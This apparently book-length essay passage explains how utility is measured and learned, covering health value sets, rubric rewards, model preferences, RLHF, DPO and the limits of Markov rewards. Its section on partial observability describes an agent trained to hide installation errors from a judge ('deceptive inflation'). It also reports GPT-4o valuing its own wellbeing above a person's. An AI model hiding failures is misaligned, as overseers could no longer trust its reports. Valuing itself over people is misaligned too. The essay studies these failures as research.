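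Researchers get the numbers by asking members of the public to trade length of life against health. If someone thinks ten years in a certain state would be as good as six years in full health, that state is worth 0.6 to them. ISPOR's *How Is Health Valued in the United Kingdom?* (2026) reports that Donna Rowen and colleagues produced the first definitive UK value set for the five-level version of EQ-5D. They fitted it to the answers of 1,200 adults, according to *EQ-5D population norms for England*. NICE, the body that assesses whether treatments are good value for the National Health Service, adopted it for assessments of adult treatments from 27 August 2026.

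Health economists multiply these values by time to get quality-adjusted life years. Suppose one treatment gives a patient an extra year in a state worth 0.5, and another raises a patient from that same state to one worth 0.9 for a year and a half. The first gains 0.5 of a quality-adjusted year and the second 0.6. If a new value set put the poorer state at 0.6 and left the better one at 0.9, the first would gain 0.6 and the second 0.45, so the ranking would reverse even though the patients felt the same as before.

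The new UK values seem to have effects of this kind. NICE says the effect depends on how much a treatment extends life and how much it improves quality of life. In a sample of 39 past decisions, cancer medicines became more cost-effective, but NICE also identified several conditions for which new treatments might become less cost-effective. The new values give relatively more weight to anxiety, depression and usual activities than the old ones, which may also change which treatments look best.

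The EQ-5D shows that a utility formula can be precise enough to guide public spending, but it is much less informative about any particular patient. Its values reflect predicted utility because they come from people who mostly have to imagine the states they are judging, and the formula averages those values. A pianist and a singer who report the same pain in their hands get the same score. Averages also differ between populations. *In varietate concordia* found separate five-level value sets for 13 European Union countries. Using averages may be acceptable for a health service that has to apply one rule to everyone, but Maya wants an assistant that knows how she differs from the average renter.

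### Criteria in words

Lambert and colleagues trace the reward models that companies now train on people's comparisons back to Bentham's calculus. One inherited assumption they list is that "any and all preferences and goals can be quantified and measured". Language models, the systems behind chatbots, seem to let designers relax this assumption, because designers can write their criteria in ordinary words and have a model work out how they apply.

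A constitution is a general statement of principles for an AI system to follow. In one method of training, a model reads two possible answers and judges which fits the principles better, and its verdicts take the place of human comparisons. A rubric is a more specific list of criteria for a particular task. A model checks an answer against each one, and the system being trained receives a reward such as

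reward = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₙcₙ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ),

where c is 1 if the answer meets a criterion and 0 if it doesn't, and w is the number of points the criterion carries.

A rubric that adds up points has the same weakness as the additive formula. If it gave separate points for "short commute" and "has a study", it would misjudge Maya's flats in the same way. But a single criterion could cover most of the interaction between the two, without anyone having to fill in a table: "Maya won't have to make a long journey most days, because the flat is near her office or has room to work at home".

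A person or a model has to interpret a criterion written as a sentence. Graders might disagree, for example, about whether a windowless box room counts as room to work at home. A constitution leaves even more to the grader, because its principles can conflict. If an honest answer would be unkind, the grader has to decide how much honesty and kindness each matter, and it may weigh them differently in the next case. A rubric makes its weights visible, so people can argue about them, but its designer has to choose them. The grader or the designer therefore still has to supply the numbers that Bentham did not provide.

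Heylighen doubts that any list of criteria could be complete. Someone buying a product might care about its price, safety, beauty, reliability and bulk, the effort of getting it, and whether the seller deserves support. Even with only 24 criteria, nobody could say exactly how elegant the product is, or whether sustainability is three times as important as safety or one and a half times. Heylighen also argues that a complete utility function is impossible because no computer could evaluate every combination of circumstances. This argument is weaker, because a formula with forty numbers can score any of 9,765,625 flats without listing them, although finding the best option may still be hard. The more serious problem is that the list may leave out a criterion. Training a system on the list then gives it no incentive to meet that criterion, and the system may learn to exploit the omission.

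### Values absorbed from text

Heylighen thinks language models largely avoid this problem because they have absorbed human values from their training text. A model learns to continue text in plausible ways, and most authors write things that their readers will find acceptable. Given the words "Killing innocent people is", a model will very probably continue with "wrong". If someone asks it for a plan to make as many paperclips as possible, it won't suggest using human bodies as raw material, even though nobody wrote a rule against this. Human values help determine which continuations are plausible, so the designer doesn't have to list them.

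People can't write down their implicit values, but they can react to particular cases. Few renters would list "not in a basement" as a criterion, but many have complained about dark flats. A language model trained on those complaints could suggest that Maya's assistant check the daylight, which the function fitted to her three flats left out. The best argument for using language models this way is that they are good at suggesting what might matter.

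Heylighen supports the claim with examples, not an experiment, and the examples are easy ones, such as killing innocent people, which almost everyone agrees is wrong. Heylighen also assumes that authors mostly express conventional morality, but novels, news reports and online quarrels contain plenty of cruelty. Later training can make a model less likely to reproduce that cruelty, though Heylighen accepts that users can sometimes get around these safeguards.

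A model that captures what people generally value also doesn't necessarily capture what Maya values. If renters choose B over C 73 per cent of the time, a model that predicts B for everyone will be right 73 per cent of the time without using any information about individual renters. If the renters have different tastes, a model that captures each renter's tastes should beat that score on choices outside its training data. But if they all waver between B and C as Maya does, even a model with their exact utilities can't do better than 73 per cent.

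Researchers already use models to simulate particular people. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) had the language model Llama 3.3 70B simulate the preferences of more than 30 politicians and other political entities on American policies. They warn that the results may not match the politicians' current views, because the model's knowledge ended in December 2023. Politicians should be among the easiest people to simulate, since they often state their positions in public. A model would have less information about Maya, who has probably never published her views on kitchens.

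The same paper also simulated a citizens' assembly, using profiles drawn from American census data. A profile lists details such as age or occupation, and the model infers the rest from what it has learned about similar people. It would predict the same preferences for two renters with identical profiles, even if one loved trains and the other hated them. A model might do better than the observers in the rental-home experiments, who knew people's weights less well than the people themselves did. But it would need evidence about the individual, and a plausible answer would not be enough to show that it had succeeded.

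### Whose preferences does a model express?

The assistant can ask a language model to predict which flat Maya would prefer, or it can ask which flat the model itself would prefer. Mazeika and colleagues studied models' own preferences. They gave 23 language models pairs of outcomes from a set of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property, and made them pick one from each pair. They presented each pair in both orders, because a model may favour whichever option comes first.

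They then fitted a utility function to each model's choices. They assumed that the utility of each outcome varies from one occasion to the next along a bell curve, with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The probability that a model picks x over y is then

P(x over y) = Φ( [μ(x) − μ(y)] / √[σ(x)² + σ(y)²] ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This resembles the noisy-choice model, but the amount of noise can differ between outcomes.

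The functions fitted larger models better. The largest models preferred x to y, y to z and z to x in fewer than 1 per cent of sampled triples. The value that larger models gave a lottery was also closer to the average value of its possible outcomes. This counts against Heylighen's argument that the many values in a language model can't be reduced to a single utility function. But when asked open questions, such as which painting they would save from a burning museum, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility only a little over 60 per cent of the time. A utility function therefore summarises their forced choices well but fails to predict many of their free answers.

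Some of the preferences were disturbing. Mazeika and colleagues asked models to compare different numbers of lives in different countries and fitted a curve for each country,

U(N) = a ln(N) + b,

where N is the number of lives. By finding the numbers at which two curves reach the same height, they could calculate an exchange rate. For GPT-4o, a model from OpenAI, about ten lives in the United States were worth one in Japan. It also valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. These rates depend on the fitted curves but, like Maya's trade-off between rent and commuting, they mainly reflect how outcomes rank.

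When asked directly, the same model may deny that it values people differently by country. It can therefore describe a widely shared human value correctly while its own choices violate that value, and a grader that checked only its direct answers against a constitution would find nothing wrong. The result is also evidence against relying only on the values a model absorbs from its training text. Mazeika and colleagues found that models' preferences become more similar as the models get larger, and suspect that this is because they learn from much of the same text. If so, that text, or the way models are trained on it, can produce values that few of the people who wrote it would accept.

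Mazeika and colleagues also retrained a model so that its choices matched those of their simulated citizens' assembly. This reduced its political bias, and the effect carried over to new questions. But the assembly's preferences were a model's predictions of what people would say. If those predictions were wrong about real citizens, the training would have introduced the same errors into the retrained model's preferences.

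## Can utility be learned from comparisons?

A list of criteria can leave out something that matters, and a model's prediction of what people want can be wrong. Maya's assistant can avoid both problems by showing her two examples of its work and asking which is better. Suppose it writes a short summary of each new listing. Maya might struggle to say what makes a summary good, but she can read two summaries of the same flat and pick the better one. Preference-based reinforcement learning uses many answers like this to estimate a reward function, then trains a system to maximize that reward.

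Learning from comparisons suits implicit utility because people can often recognise a good result that they couldn't have described. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) points out that someone who can't give a paragraph a meaningful score can still reliably say that one response is better than another. Systems that summarise text provide some evidence for this. *Advances in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Abdelkareem, Shehata and Karray, 2024) reports that training on preferences matched people's judgements of quality more closely than training on ROUGE, a formula that counts the words a summary shares with a reference summary.

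### From answers to a policy

The assistant writes two summaries of the same listing, x, and asks Maya to choose one. The summary she picks is y_w, for winner, and the other is y_l, for loser. A reward model r, usually a neural network, gives each summary a score. Under the noisy-choice model, the probability that she picks y_w is logistic( r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) ), where logistic(z) = 1 / [1 + exp(−z)].

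Training adjusts the network to make the answers people actually gave as probable as possible. In practice, this means minimising

loss = − average of ln logistic( r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) ).

Suppose that 73 per cent of the time, Maya picks a summary that mentions daylight over one that doesn't. If the reward model scores the two equally, it gives each summary a probability of one half, and the average loss is 0.69. With a gap of one unit between the scores, the loss falls to 0.58. With a gap of two units, it rises to 0.67, because the model now gives the other summary a probability of only about 12 per cent, while Maya picks it 27 per cent of the time. So training leads to a gap of about one unit.

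The assistant then writes many new summaries, which Maya never sees, and the reward model scores them. Reinforcement learning makes high-scoring summaries more likely. Developers of language models usually maximise

average reward − β × D(π, π_ref),

where π is the new policy, π_ref is the model before this stage of training, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the new policy's probabilities have moved from the old ones. The penalty keeps the system close to the kind of text people have compared, since the scores may be badly wrong elsewhere.

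### From backflips to chatbots

The method became widely known through *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), by Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind. People watched pairs of short clips of a simulated robot or an Atari video game and said which clip was better. The reward model scored each moment of a clip, and the clip's score was the sum of those scores. According to an online summary of the paper, the researchers used 700 comparisons for the robotics tasks and 5,500 for the Atari games, and people judged less than 1 per cent of what the systems did.

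Christiano and colleagues also taught a simulated robot to do a backflip, which is easy to recognise but hard to define in terms of joint angles and speeds. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* reports that this took 900 bits of feedback. Since a choice between two clips gives at most one bit, that is about 900 comparisons, or roughly an hour of someone's time. They estimated that 5,000 comparisons took five hours and would cost about $36 at the American minimum wage.

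Using clips reduced the judges' work. Abdelkareem and colleagues explain that single actions are hard to compare because the judge has to know what each action will eventually lead to. Complete recordings show the results but take longer to watch. A clip is a compromise, although the judge still has to guess what happens after it ends.

Researchers soon applied the method to language models, first for tasks such as summarising text and following instructions. Rawat credits Ouyang and colleagues (2022) with formalising the standard sequence, in which a language model first imitates good answers written by people, then developers train a reward model on comparisons, and finally the language model learns from the reward model's scores. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, attributes much of ChatGPT's success to this approach. It is now only one part of the training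 that follows a model's initial training on text. Developers train models on mathematics and programming with automatic checks of whether an answer is right, and use comparisons mostly for style and for preferences that are hard to quantify.

### Training without a separate reward model

Training a reward model and then running reinforcement learning is complicated and takes a lot of computer memory. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, explain how direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, combines the two steps. It starts from the fact that the objective with the penalty has an exact solution:

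π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) × exp( r(x, y)/β ) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the policy:

r(x, y) = β ln[ π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ] + β ln Z(x).

Nobody can calculate Z(x), because it is a sum over every possible answer. But the loss depends only on the difference between two answers to the same prompt, and Z(x) is the same for both, so it cancels. Substituting the rest into the loss leaves

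loss = − average of ln logistic( β ln[ π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x) ] − β ln[ π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x) ] ).

The policy is now the only unknown, and developers can train it directly on the comparisons. Suppose the assistant was equally likely to write either summary before training, and 73 per cent of the time Maya picks the one that mentions daylight. With β at 1, the assistant learns to write that summary 2.7 times as often as the other, and with β at 0.5, 7.4 times as often.

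DPO removes the separate reward model but still assumes that the noisy-choice model describes how people answer. If that assumption is wrong, the error directly affects the policy. The derivation also assumes that the policy is the exact solution for some reward, which DPO doesn't enforce during training. Zeng and colleagues give an example with three possible answers. The original model gives the first two a probability of one half each and never produces the third. The only comparison in the data favours the first answer over the second, so nobody has judged the third. Reinforcement learning with a reward model would produce a policy that always gives the first answer. DPO might do the same, but it could also produce a policy that gives the third answer most of the time, because its loss is lowest whenever the second answer has zero probability.

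This also seems to matter in practice. In a test that Zeng and colleagues cite, GPT-4 chose answers from a model trained by reinforcement learning 42 per cent of the time and answers from a DPO model 30 per cent of the time, with ties for the rest. Zeng and colleagues also calculated the reward implied by a DPO policy. That reward was higher for the better answer in only 51 per cent of pairs on RewardBench, against 71 per cent for a separate reward model. A policy can therefore give reasonably good answers even when very little information about people's preferences can be recovered from it.

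### What unlimited comparisons would settle

Even with unlimited comparisons, many reward functions fit the data equally well. Zeng and colleagues note that the best-fitting reward is unique only if we already know the reward of one reference answer. Comparisons identify the differences in reward between answers to the same prompt, in units of the noise, but not the absolute reward of each answer. In Rawat's example, the prompt is an engine's mileage and the answers are to keep or replace the engine. The recovered rewards are too low by 0.76 at low mileage and too high by 0.10 at high mileage, yet they predict every preference perfectly.

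The assistant can therefore learn which summary Maya prefers for each flat, but not whether its best summary of flat B is more useful to her than its best summary of flat C. It can write the summaries without knowing this, but would need to know it to decide which listing to spend more time on.

When a task takes several steps, the level of the rewards can change what the machine should do. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell et al., 2022) describes an agent that loses 1 point for every step it takes before reaching a goal, so its best policy is to get there quickly. If we add 2 to every reward, the agent gains 1 point per step, and its best policy is never to arrive. But the change adds the same amount to the totals of any two clips of equal length, so no number of comparisons between such clips can show which reward is right.

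Comparing complete histories solves this problem, because a long history gains more from the extra points than a short one. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) cites a proof by Skalse and colleagues that comparisons of complete histories determine the return of every history up to a single constant, which is enough to determine the best policy. The proof assumes that the judge sees everything that happened and follows the noisy-choice model exactly.

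Learning utility from comparisons also requires some noise in the person's answers. Knox and colleagues imagine a choice between a safe action worth 0 and a gamble with an even chance of losing 10 or winning a prize. If the prize is 11, the gamble is worth taking on average, and if it is 9, it isn't. Someone whose answers contain no noise will rank winning above playing safe and playing safe above losing, whether the prize is 9 or 11. Their comparisons then reveal only an order, like Maya's riskless choices between flats.

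### Judging a clip by its reward or by its mistakes

All these results depend on knowing how a person's utility leads to an answer. Most work on clips assumes that people prefer the clip with more total reward. Knox and colleagues doubt this, and give an example with two clips of a car. In one, the car speeds towards a brick wall, but the clip ends before the car hits it. In the other, the car is about to crash but swerves and only scrapes the wall. Most people would presumably say the second shows better driving, even though it is the only one with any damage.

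Their alternative is that people judge a clip by its regret, which is how far it falls short of the best possible decisions. When actions have predictable results,

regret = V*(start) − [ summed reward + V*(end) ],

where V* is the highest return still available from a given situation. The noisy-choice formula then uses the difference in regret instead of the difference in summed reward. Suppose a crash costs 50 and a scrape costs 5.

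| Clip | V* at start | Summed reward | V* at end | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speeds towards the wall | 0 | 0 | −50 | 50 |
| Swerves and scrapes it | −5 | −5 | 0 | 0 |

The first clip is better by 5 on summed reward and worse by 50 on regret. If people judge by regret, a model fitted on the assumption that they judge by summed reward will estimate that they like scraping walls more than driving on an open road.

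Knox and colleagues tested the two theories on people recruited online. Participants learned to drive a delivery van around a grid of 100 squares. Reaching the destination earned $50, hitting a sheep cost $50, and each move cost a dollar or two, with small adjustments for coins and roadblocks. Participants then compared 40 to 50 pairs of short clips. After removing people who had misunderstood the task, the researchers had 1,812 answers from 50 participants.

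| Theory of how people judge | Loss on new answers |
|---|---|
| They guess | 0.69 |
| By summed reward | 0.62 |
| By regret | 0.57 |

A lower loss means better predictions. These losses correspond to giving people's actual answers a typical probability of 50, 54 and 57 per cent. Regret therefore predicts answers better than summed reward, but neither predicts them very well. Stronger evidence comes from pairs of clips with a fixed difference in summed reward. People still tended to prefer the clip in which the van's prospects had improved more, which summed reward alone can't explain.

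The choice of theory also affected what the machine learned. With about 180 or more answers, both theories led to nearly optimal driving, though regret usually did slightly better. With roughly 18 to 90 answers, regret led to nearly optimal driving more often than summed reward did. The comparison was fairly generous to summed reward, because the researchers had collected a second batch of answers specifically to help it. Without that batch, summed reward produced driving worse than random moves.

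The researchers told participants what everything was worth, so the experiment tested how people turn a known reward into a judgement. It did not test whether the method can discover what people privately want, which is an important limitation for anyone trying to learn utility. Judging by regret also requires some idea of what the best decision would have been, which is reasonable to expect for a van on a small grid but less so for a patient comparing two courses of treatment.

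The two theories often agree for single answers from a chatbot. Knox and colleagues show that they agree when both clips start in the same situation and finish the task, as long as actions have predictable results. The theories differ when an answer is one step in a longer conversation. Suppose the assistant asks Maya whether she works from home before recommending a flat. The question does nothing for her by itself, but asking it may be the best thing to do. If she favours it for that reason, a machine that assumes summed reward may learn that she enjoys being asked questions.

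### Judges who see only part of what happened

Maya chooses between summaries of a flat she hasn't visited, so she may well prefer one that leaves out the damp. Lang and colleagues study judges who infer what happened from incomplete evidence and answer according to the return they then expect. Ordinary training on those answers finds the policy that looks best to the judges, which may not be the best policy.

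In one of the paper's examples, an agent installs software while the judge sees only a log. The agent can install the software and let any errors appear in the log, install it and hide any errors, or skip the job. Suppose the installation works half the time. A success is worth 10, a failure that appears in the log −5, and a hidden failure −6, because the user discovers it later. Skipping is worth 0. If the log is empty, the judge thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the agent hid a failure and a 90 per cent chance that it skipped the job, so the judge values an empty log at −0.6.

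| What the agent does | How good it looks on average | How good it is on average |
|---|---|---|
| Installs openly | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Installs and hides errors | 4.7 | 2.0 |
| Skips the job | −0.6 | 0 |

Training on this judge's answers teaches the agent to hide errors. Lang and colleagues use the term "deceptive inflation" for cases like this, where the agent scores better by making the judge overestimate its performance more. With these numbers, open installation would look better to the judge only if the judge thought an empty log had more than a five-in-six chance of concealing a failure.

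A suspicious judge can cause the opposite problem. Suppose a different program always installs successfully and is worth 10 to the user, but the log stays empty unless the agent prints a long report, and reading the report lowers that value by 2. If the judge thinks an empty log is equally likely to mean success or a skipped job worth 0, the judge values an empty log at 5 and a success with a report at 8. The agent learns to print the report, which gives the judge a more accurate picture but leaves the user with 8 instead of 10. Lang and colleagues call this overjustification.

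Lang and colleagues prove that when the log depends only on what happened, and the policies that look best are not actually the best, the trained policy must show at least one of these failures. The proof also covers DPO, because removing the reward model doesn't give the judge better information. The proof doesn't assume an intention to deceive. They also cite experiments by Denison and colleagues and by Wen and colleagues in which language models learned deceptive behaviour from the feedback of judges with partial information or limited time.

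Designers could correct for the judge's ignorance if they knew exactly what the judge would believe after seeing each log. In four small simulations, the standard method never found the best action, while a method given the judge's beliefs found it in three, though Lang and colleagues attribute one of those successes to luck. Even with this knowledge, some ambiguity can remain. If a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent was prepared to hide errors, designers can learn only an average value for the two cases from the judge's answers. A reward function could therefore place a huge value on success with hiding switched on and still fit those answers perfectly.

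A similar difficulty arose with flat B and the bar, where the assistant misread Maya's preferences because it misjudged her beliefs. The assistant could ask Maya what she knew, but a company with thousands of judges would need a model of what each of them believed about every output, which seems unrealistic for complex tasks. It may be easier to show judges more of what happened, or to let them question the system, provided its answers are honest.

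### What comparisons cost

Zeng and colleagues report that demonstrations usually cost more than comparisons, since a person has to write a whole answer instead of choosing between two. Some tasks are practically impossible to demonstrate. Hardly anyone, for example, could control a simulated robot's joints well enough to make it do a backflip. Demonstrations also tend to limit a system to what the demonstrators can do, whereas a reward model can give a higher score to an answer that is better than any they wrote. But a comparison contains very little information. If Maya spent all afternoon choosing between bad summaries, the assistant might still not learn what a good one looks like, whereas a single summary she wrote herself would give it an example to start from.

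Developers therefore use both demonstrations and comparisons. Zeng and colleagues train one reward model on the two by treating each expert demonstration as the winner of a comparison with the language model's own answer. This raised accuracy on RewardBench from 71.2 to 72.6 per cent, a small gain that depends on the experts' answers being better than the model's.

Written criteria can be cheaper still, because a language model can apply them to any number of answers. Rawat cites Lee and colleagues (2023), who found that comparisons labelled by a language model worked about as well as human ones for summaries and dialogue. But the preferences then come from the developer's principles and the labelling model's training, so it is harder to say whose utility the reward represents. Labelling with language models is already common. GPT-4 labelled UltraFeedback, a well-known collection with 64,000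 prompts, which Zeng and colleagues used to train the reward models in their tests.

Human answers that are easy to collect can also be hard to learn from if they contain errors. Abdelkareem and colleagues describe a benchmark that replaced the human judge with a simulated one and varied its error rate. Two leading methods did well only when the judge made no errors.

### How well reward models predict people's judgements

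Published accuracy figures for reward models vary widely with the test. *WildReward* (2026) reports that two public models picked the better answer in 90 and 94 per cent of pairs on RewardBench, but agreed with people only 61 and 64 per cent of the time on PPE, a collection of human preferences where guessing would give 50 per cent.

Many of the benchmarks partly measure something other than preference. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) reports that the newer RewardBench 2 has 1,865 test items, and that the reward model usually has to pick the best of four answers. The items cover mathematics, factual accuracy, safety and instruction following. Another benchmark, JudgeBench, focuses on factual and logical correctness. A reward model that is good at mathematics can do well on such tests without being good at predicting what people like.

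*DualEval* (2026) reports accuracy on real human choices, leaving out ties.

| Subject | Pairs | Proprietary reward model | Public reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 120 | 87.5% | 70.8% |
| General | 376 | 74.2% | 59.6% |
| Coding | 195 | 73.9% | 57.3% |
| Miscellaneous | 200 | 71.5% | 65.5% |

Both models did best on mathematics, where people can usually agree on which answer is right. With only 195 pairs, the public model's score on coding is barely distinguishable from guessing.

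*TrustRoboReward* (2026) tested how well reward models judge robot performances, using 1,000 cases. The best small model's judgments had a correlation of 0.42 with human ratings when it scored single performances and 0.55 when it compared two. Every model tested agreed with people more closely when it made comparisons, so absolute scoring seems to be hard for machines as well as people.

Some of the disagreement comes from people's inconsistency, since even a perfect model of Maya's utility can't predict on which days she will waver. A model with 64 per cent accuracy on noisy answers could therefore still be fairly good. But noise can't explain every shortfall. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests whether reward models can predict the preferences of particular users. No model reached 76 per cent in any subject, although the paper's reference judge was almost perfect. Larger models weren't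 reliably better. A model with 7 billion parameters beat a related one with 20 billion in all three subjects.

Accuracy on pairs also doesn't fully predict how a trained system will behave. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) warns that a reward model can be very accurate on data like its training data and still produce a badly aligned system. A test measures how often the model is right about ordinary pairs of answers, but Maya's assistant might write a thousand summaries and send her the one with the highest score, which may have come out on top because the reward model overrates it.

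## Can a single number represent what a person values?

Suppose the assistant's reward model correctly predicted every judgement Maya would ever make. The assistant would still have to store this knowledge in some form, usually as a reward function. Some preferences don't fit that form because they depend on what has already happened, and others because they don't rank the options from best to worst.

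### The case for a single number

According to the computer scientist Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis, having a goal or purpose amounts to maximising the expected total of one number over time. Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton later argued in *Reward is Enough* (2021) that maximising reward could also account for intelligence and all the abilities associated with it. They accept that an agent may have many objectives, but think one number can represent a weighted combination of them.

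*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) works out what preferences must be like for the hypothesis to hold. The preferences are between histories, which are sequences of observations and actions, and between lotteries over histories. If they satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms, every history has a utility, and the reward for each step can be the amount that step adds to the utility. But this amount may depend on everything that happened earlier, so a system might need to remember all of it to calculate the reward.

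Most reinforcement learning instead uses a Markov reward, which depends only on the latest state and action. This requires a fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference. If the same step t comes before two possible futures, A and B, it can shrink the gap in utility between them only by a factor that doesn't depend on the futures:

u(t, then A) − u(t, then B) = γ(t) × [u(A) − u(B)], with γ(t) between 0 and 1.

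Bowling and colleagues prove that preferences satisfy all five axioms exactly when some reward r and discount γ give

u(t, then h) = r(t) + γ(t) × u(h)

for every step t and later history h. This is the usual return, except that the discount can vary from step to step.

A promise can violate the fifth axiom. Suppose staying home on Saturday is worth 2 to Maya and helping a friend move is worth 1. If she promises on Friday to help, helping is still worth 1, but staying home is now worth −3. The value of helping minus the value of staying home has changed from −1 to 4, so γ would have to be −4, which the axiom doesn't allow. A Markov reward can represent this preference only if the description of Saturday includes the promise. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* gives keeping promises as an example of what reward functions can't easily express.

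### A small task that no Markov reward can express

In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) asked which tasks a designer can convey through a Markov reward. They define a task in three ways: as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of trajectories, which are sequences of states and actions of a fixed length. The rankings may leave some pairs unranked. For example, a ranking of trajectories could express a wish to reach a goal safely within thirty steps or, failing that, a halfway point within twenty. They prove that each definition includes some tasks that no Markov reward can express.

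One of their examples has two states and two actions, and the task is to take each action in exactly one state. Suppose the assistant sends Maya one listing in the morning and one in the evening, each for a flat near her office or near the park. She wants one of each, in either order. In the morning, the reward is a for an office flat and b for a park flat. In the evening, the rewards are c and d respectively.

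- Office then park must beat office twice, so a + d > a + c, which means d > c.
- Park then office must beat park twice, so b + c > b + d, which means c > d.

These can't both be true, so no choice of the four rewards works.

*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) gives a more general explanation. If two policies are optimal for a Markov reward, so is any policy that takes some of its actions from one and some from the other. A designer can't use a Markov reward to tell a robot to pick any direction and stick to it, because a robot that mixed directions would do equally well. A Markov reward also can't require randomness. Playing rock, paper and scissors with equal probability can be one of the optimal policies, but it can't be the only one.

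To see how common the problem is, Abel and colleagues generated random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, mostly with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting they tried, some sets were impossible to express, and more were impossible when the policies within a set differed more. The tasks people want are presumably less random, so these results don't show how often designers will face the problem.

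Abel and colleagues give designers an efficient algorithm that either finds a suitable reward for a task or shows that none exists. They also prove that even when a task has a suitable reward in each of several environments, there may be no single reward that works in all of them. This weakens one of the main arguments for reward functions, that they carry over to new circumstances.

### Giving the reward a memory

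The assistant can handle Maya's two listings if the evening state includes what it sent in the morning, because it can then get a reward of 1 for sending the other kind. Adding the promise to the description of Saturday works the same way.

Bowling and colleagues point out that memory also helps a system act on some attitudes to risk. Suppose a coin toss gives a system 0 or 1, and the system then chooses whether to add 0 or 1. Its designer scores each policy by its average total minus λ times the variance. Always adding 1 gives a total of 1 or 2, which scores 1.5 − 0.25λ. Adding 1 after a 0, and 0 after a 1, always gives a total of 1, which scores 1. The second policy is better if λ is more than 2, but the system can follow it only if it remembers the result of the toss.

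If the assistant sends 30 listings of two kinds, there are 2³⁰ possible records, or more than a billion, and it will never experience most of them. Remembering everything is therefore impractical, and the assistant needs to remember only what matters.

*Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) provides a compact way to do this. A reward machine has a few memory states and moves between them when particular events happen. The reward depends on both the current memory state and what the system does. In one example, a robot has to deliver coffee to an office without stepping on any decorations.

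| Memory state | Event | Next memory state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| No coffee yet | picks up coffee | has coffee | 0 |
| No coffee yet | breaks a decoration | finished | 0 |
| Has coffee | reaches the office | finished | 1 |
| Has coffee | breaks a decoration | finished | 0 |

The reward becomes Markov when the state includes the memory of whether the robot has coffee as well as the robot's position. Position alone isn't enough, because reaching the office earns 1 with coffee and nothing without it. On a grid of 100 squares, the robot has about 200 states to learn about. Toro Icarte and colleagues found that a system learns faster when it is given the machine's structure, since it can treat getting the coffee and delivering it as separate problems.

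A reward machine can't count without limit, because it has only finitely many memory states. Maya could use one to ask for at most three basement flats, but not to ask for equal numbers of office flats and park flats over a search of unlimited length. Someone also has to decide in advance which events matter and how to detect them. It is easy to detect that a robot has picked up coffee, but much harder to detect that Maya has made a promise.

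Temporal logic describes whole histories with formulas such as "eventually deliver the coffee, and never break a decoration". *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives an ordering of policies that temporal logic and reward machines can express but Markov rewards can't. But a history either satisfies a formula or doesn't, so if nothing depends on chance, one formula can sort policies into only two groups. It can't represent Maya's ranking of flats B, C and A, which an ordinary reward function represents easily.

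### Using several numbers

Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, argue that a system should receive a vector of rewards, one for each objective. They point out that some good compromises can't win under any fixed weighting of the objectives. Suppose one flat scores 10 for commute and 0 for quiet, a second scores 0 and 10, and a third scores 4 for both. If the weights add up to 1, the third flat's weighted total is always 4, while at least one of the other flats has a total of 5 or more.

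That is an argument against fixed weights more than against single numbers. If Maya judges a flat by its weaker feature, the three flats score 0, 0 and 4, so the balanced one scores highest. The problem comes back when rewards accumulate over time, because the smaller of two totals isn't generally a sum of separate rewards, so the system would have to keep track of both totals.

Vamplew and colleagues also mention lexicographic preferences, in which one objective has absolute priority. Maya might choose the safest flat and compare rents only between equally safe ones. If safety and rent both vary continuously, no single number can represent these preferences. Each level of safety would need its own stretch of the number line for ranking rents, and there are more levels than separate stretches. But a single number works for a finite list of flats, and hardly anyone would refuse a free flat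 because another was very slightly safer.

The more practical advantage of vectors is that they make it easier to adapt. If Maya starts working from home, an assistant that kept commute and rent separate can change their weights immediately, while one that received only the total would have to start learning again.

Vectors can also express more tasks than a single reward can. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves that for any set of deterministic policies, there is a vector of Markov rewards that characterises it. For Maya's two listings, one reward could count office flats and another could count park flats, and the task could require at least one of each.

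Bowling and colleagues reply that this extra flexibility means violating at least one axiom. Requirements of this kind can violate independence, for example. Suppose Maya wants the best flat she can get while keeping her expected rent at or below 1,200. Flat X costs 1,300 and has a quality of 10, and flat Y costs 1,200 and has a quality of 5, so she has to choose Y. Now suppose she has an even chance of getting the flat she picks, and otherwise gets a poor one that costs 900 and has a quality of 0. Her expected rent is 1,100 if she picks X and 1,050 if she picks Y. Both are within her limit, so she should pick X. Adding the same chance of the poor flat to both options has reversed her preference, so no utility function can represent it. A limit on expected rent would be strange for one tenant but quite normal for a charity that rents hundreds of flats.

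### Neither better, worse nor equal

*The Possibility of Parity* (Chang, 2002) raises a different objection to completeness, which Chang calls the small-improvement argument. In Chang's example, someone thinks carefully about whether to become a lawyer or a philosopher and concludes that neither career is better. If the two were exactly equal, adding $1,000 to the lawyer's salary would make law better. Yet the extra money doesn't seem to make law better, so the careers weren't equal to begin with.

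No utility function can represent these judgements. If neither career is better, the function has to give them the same number:

u(law) = u(philosophy).

The raise improves the legal career, so

u(law + $1,000) > u(law) = u(philosophy).

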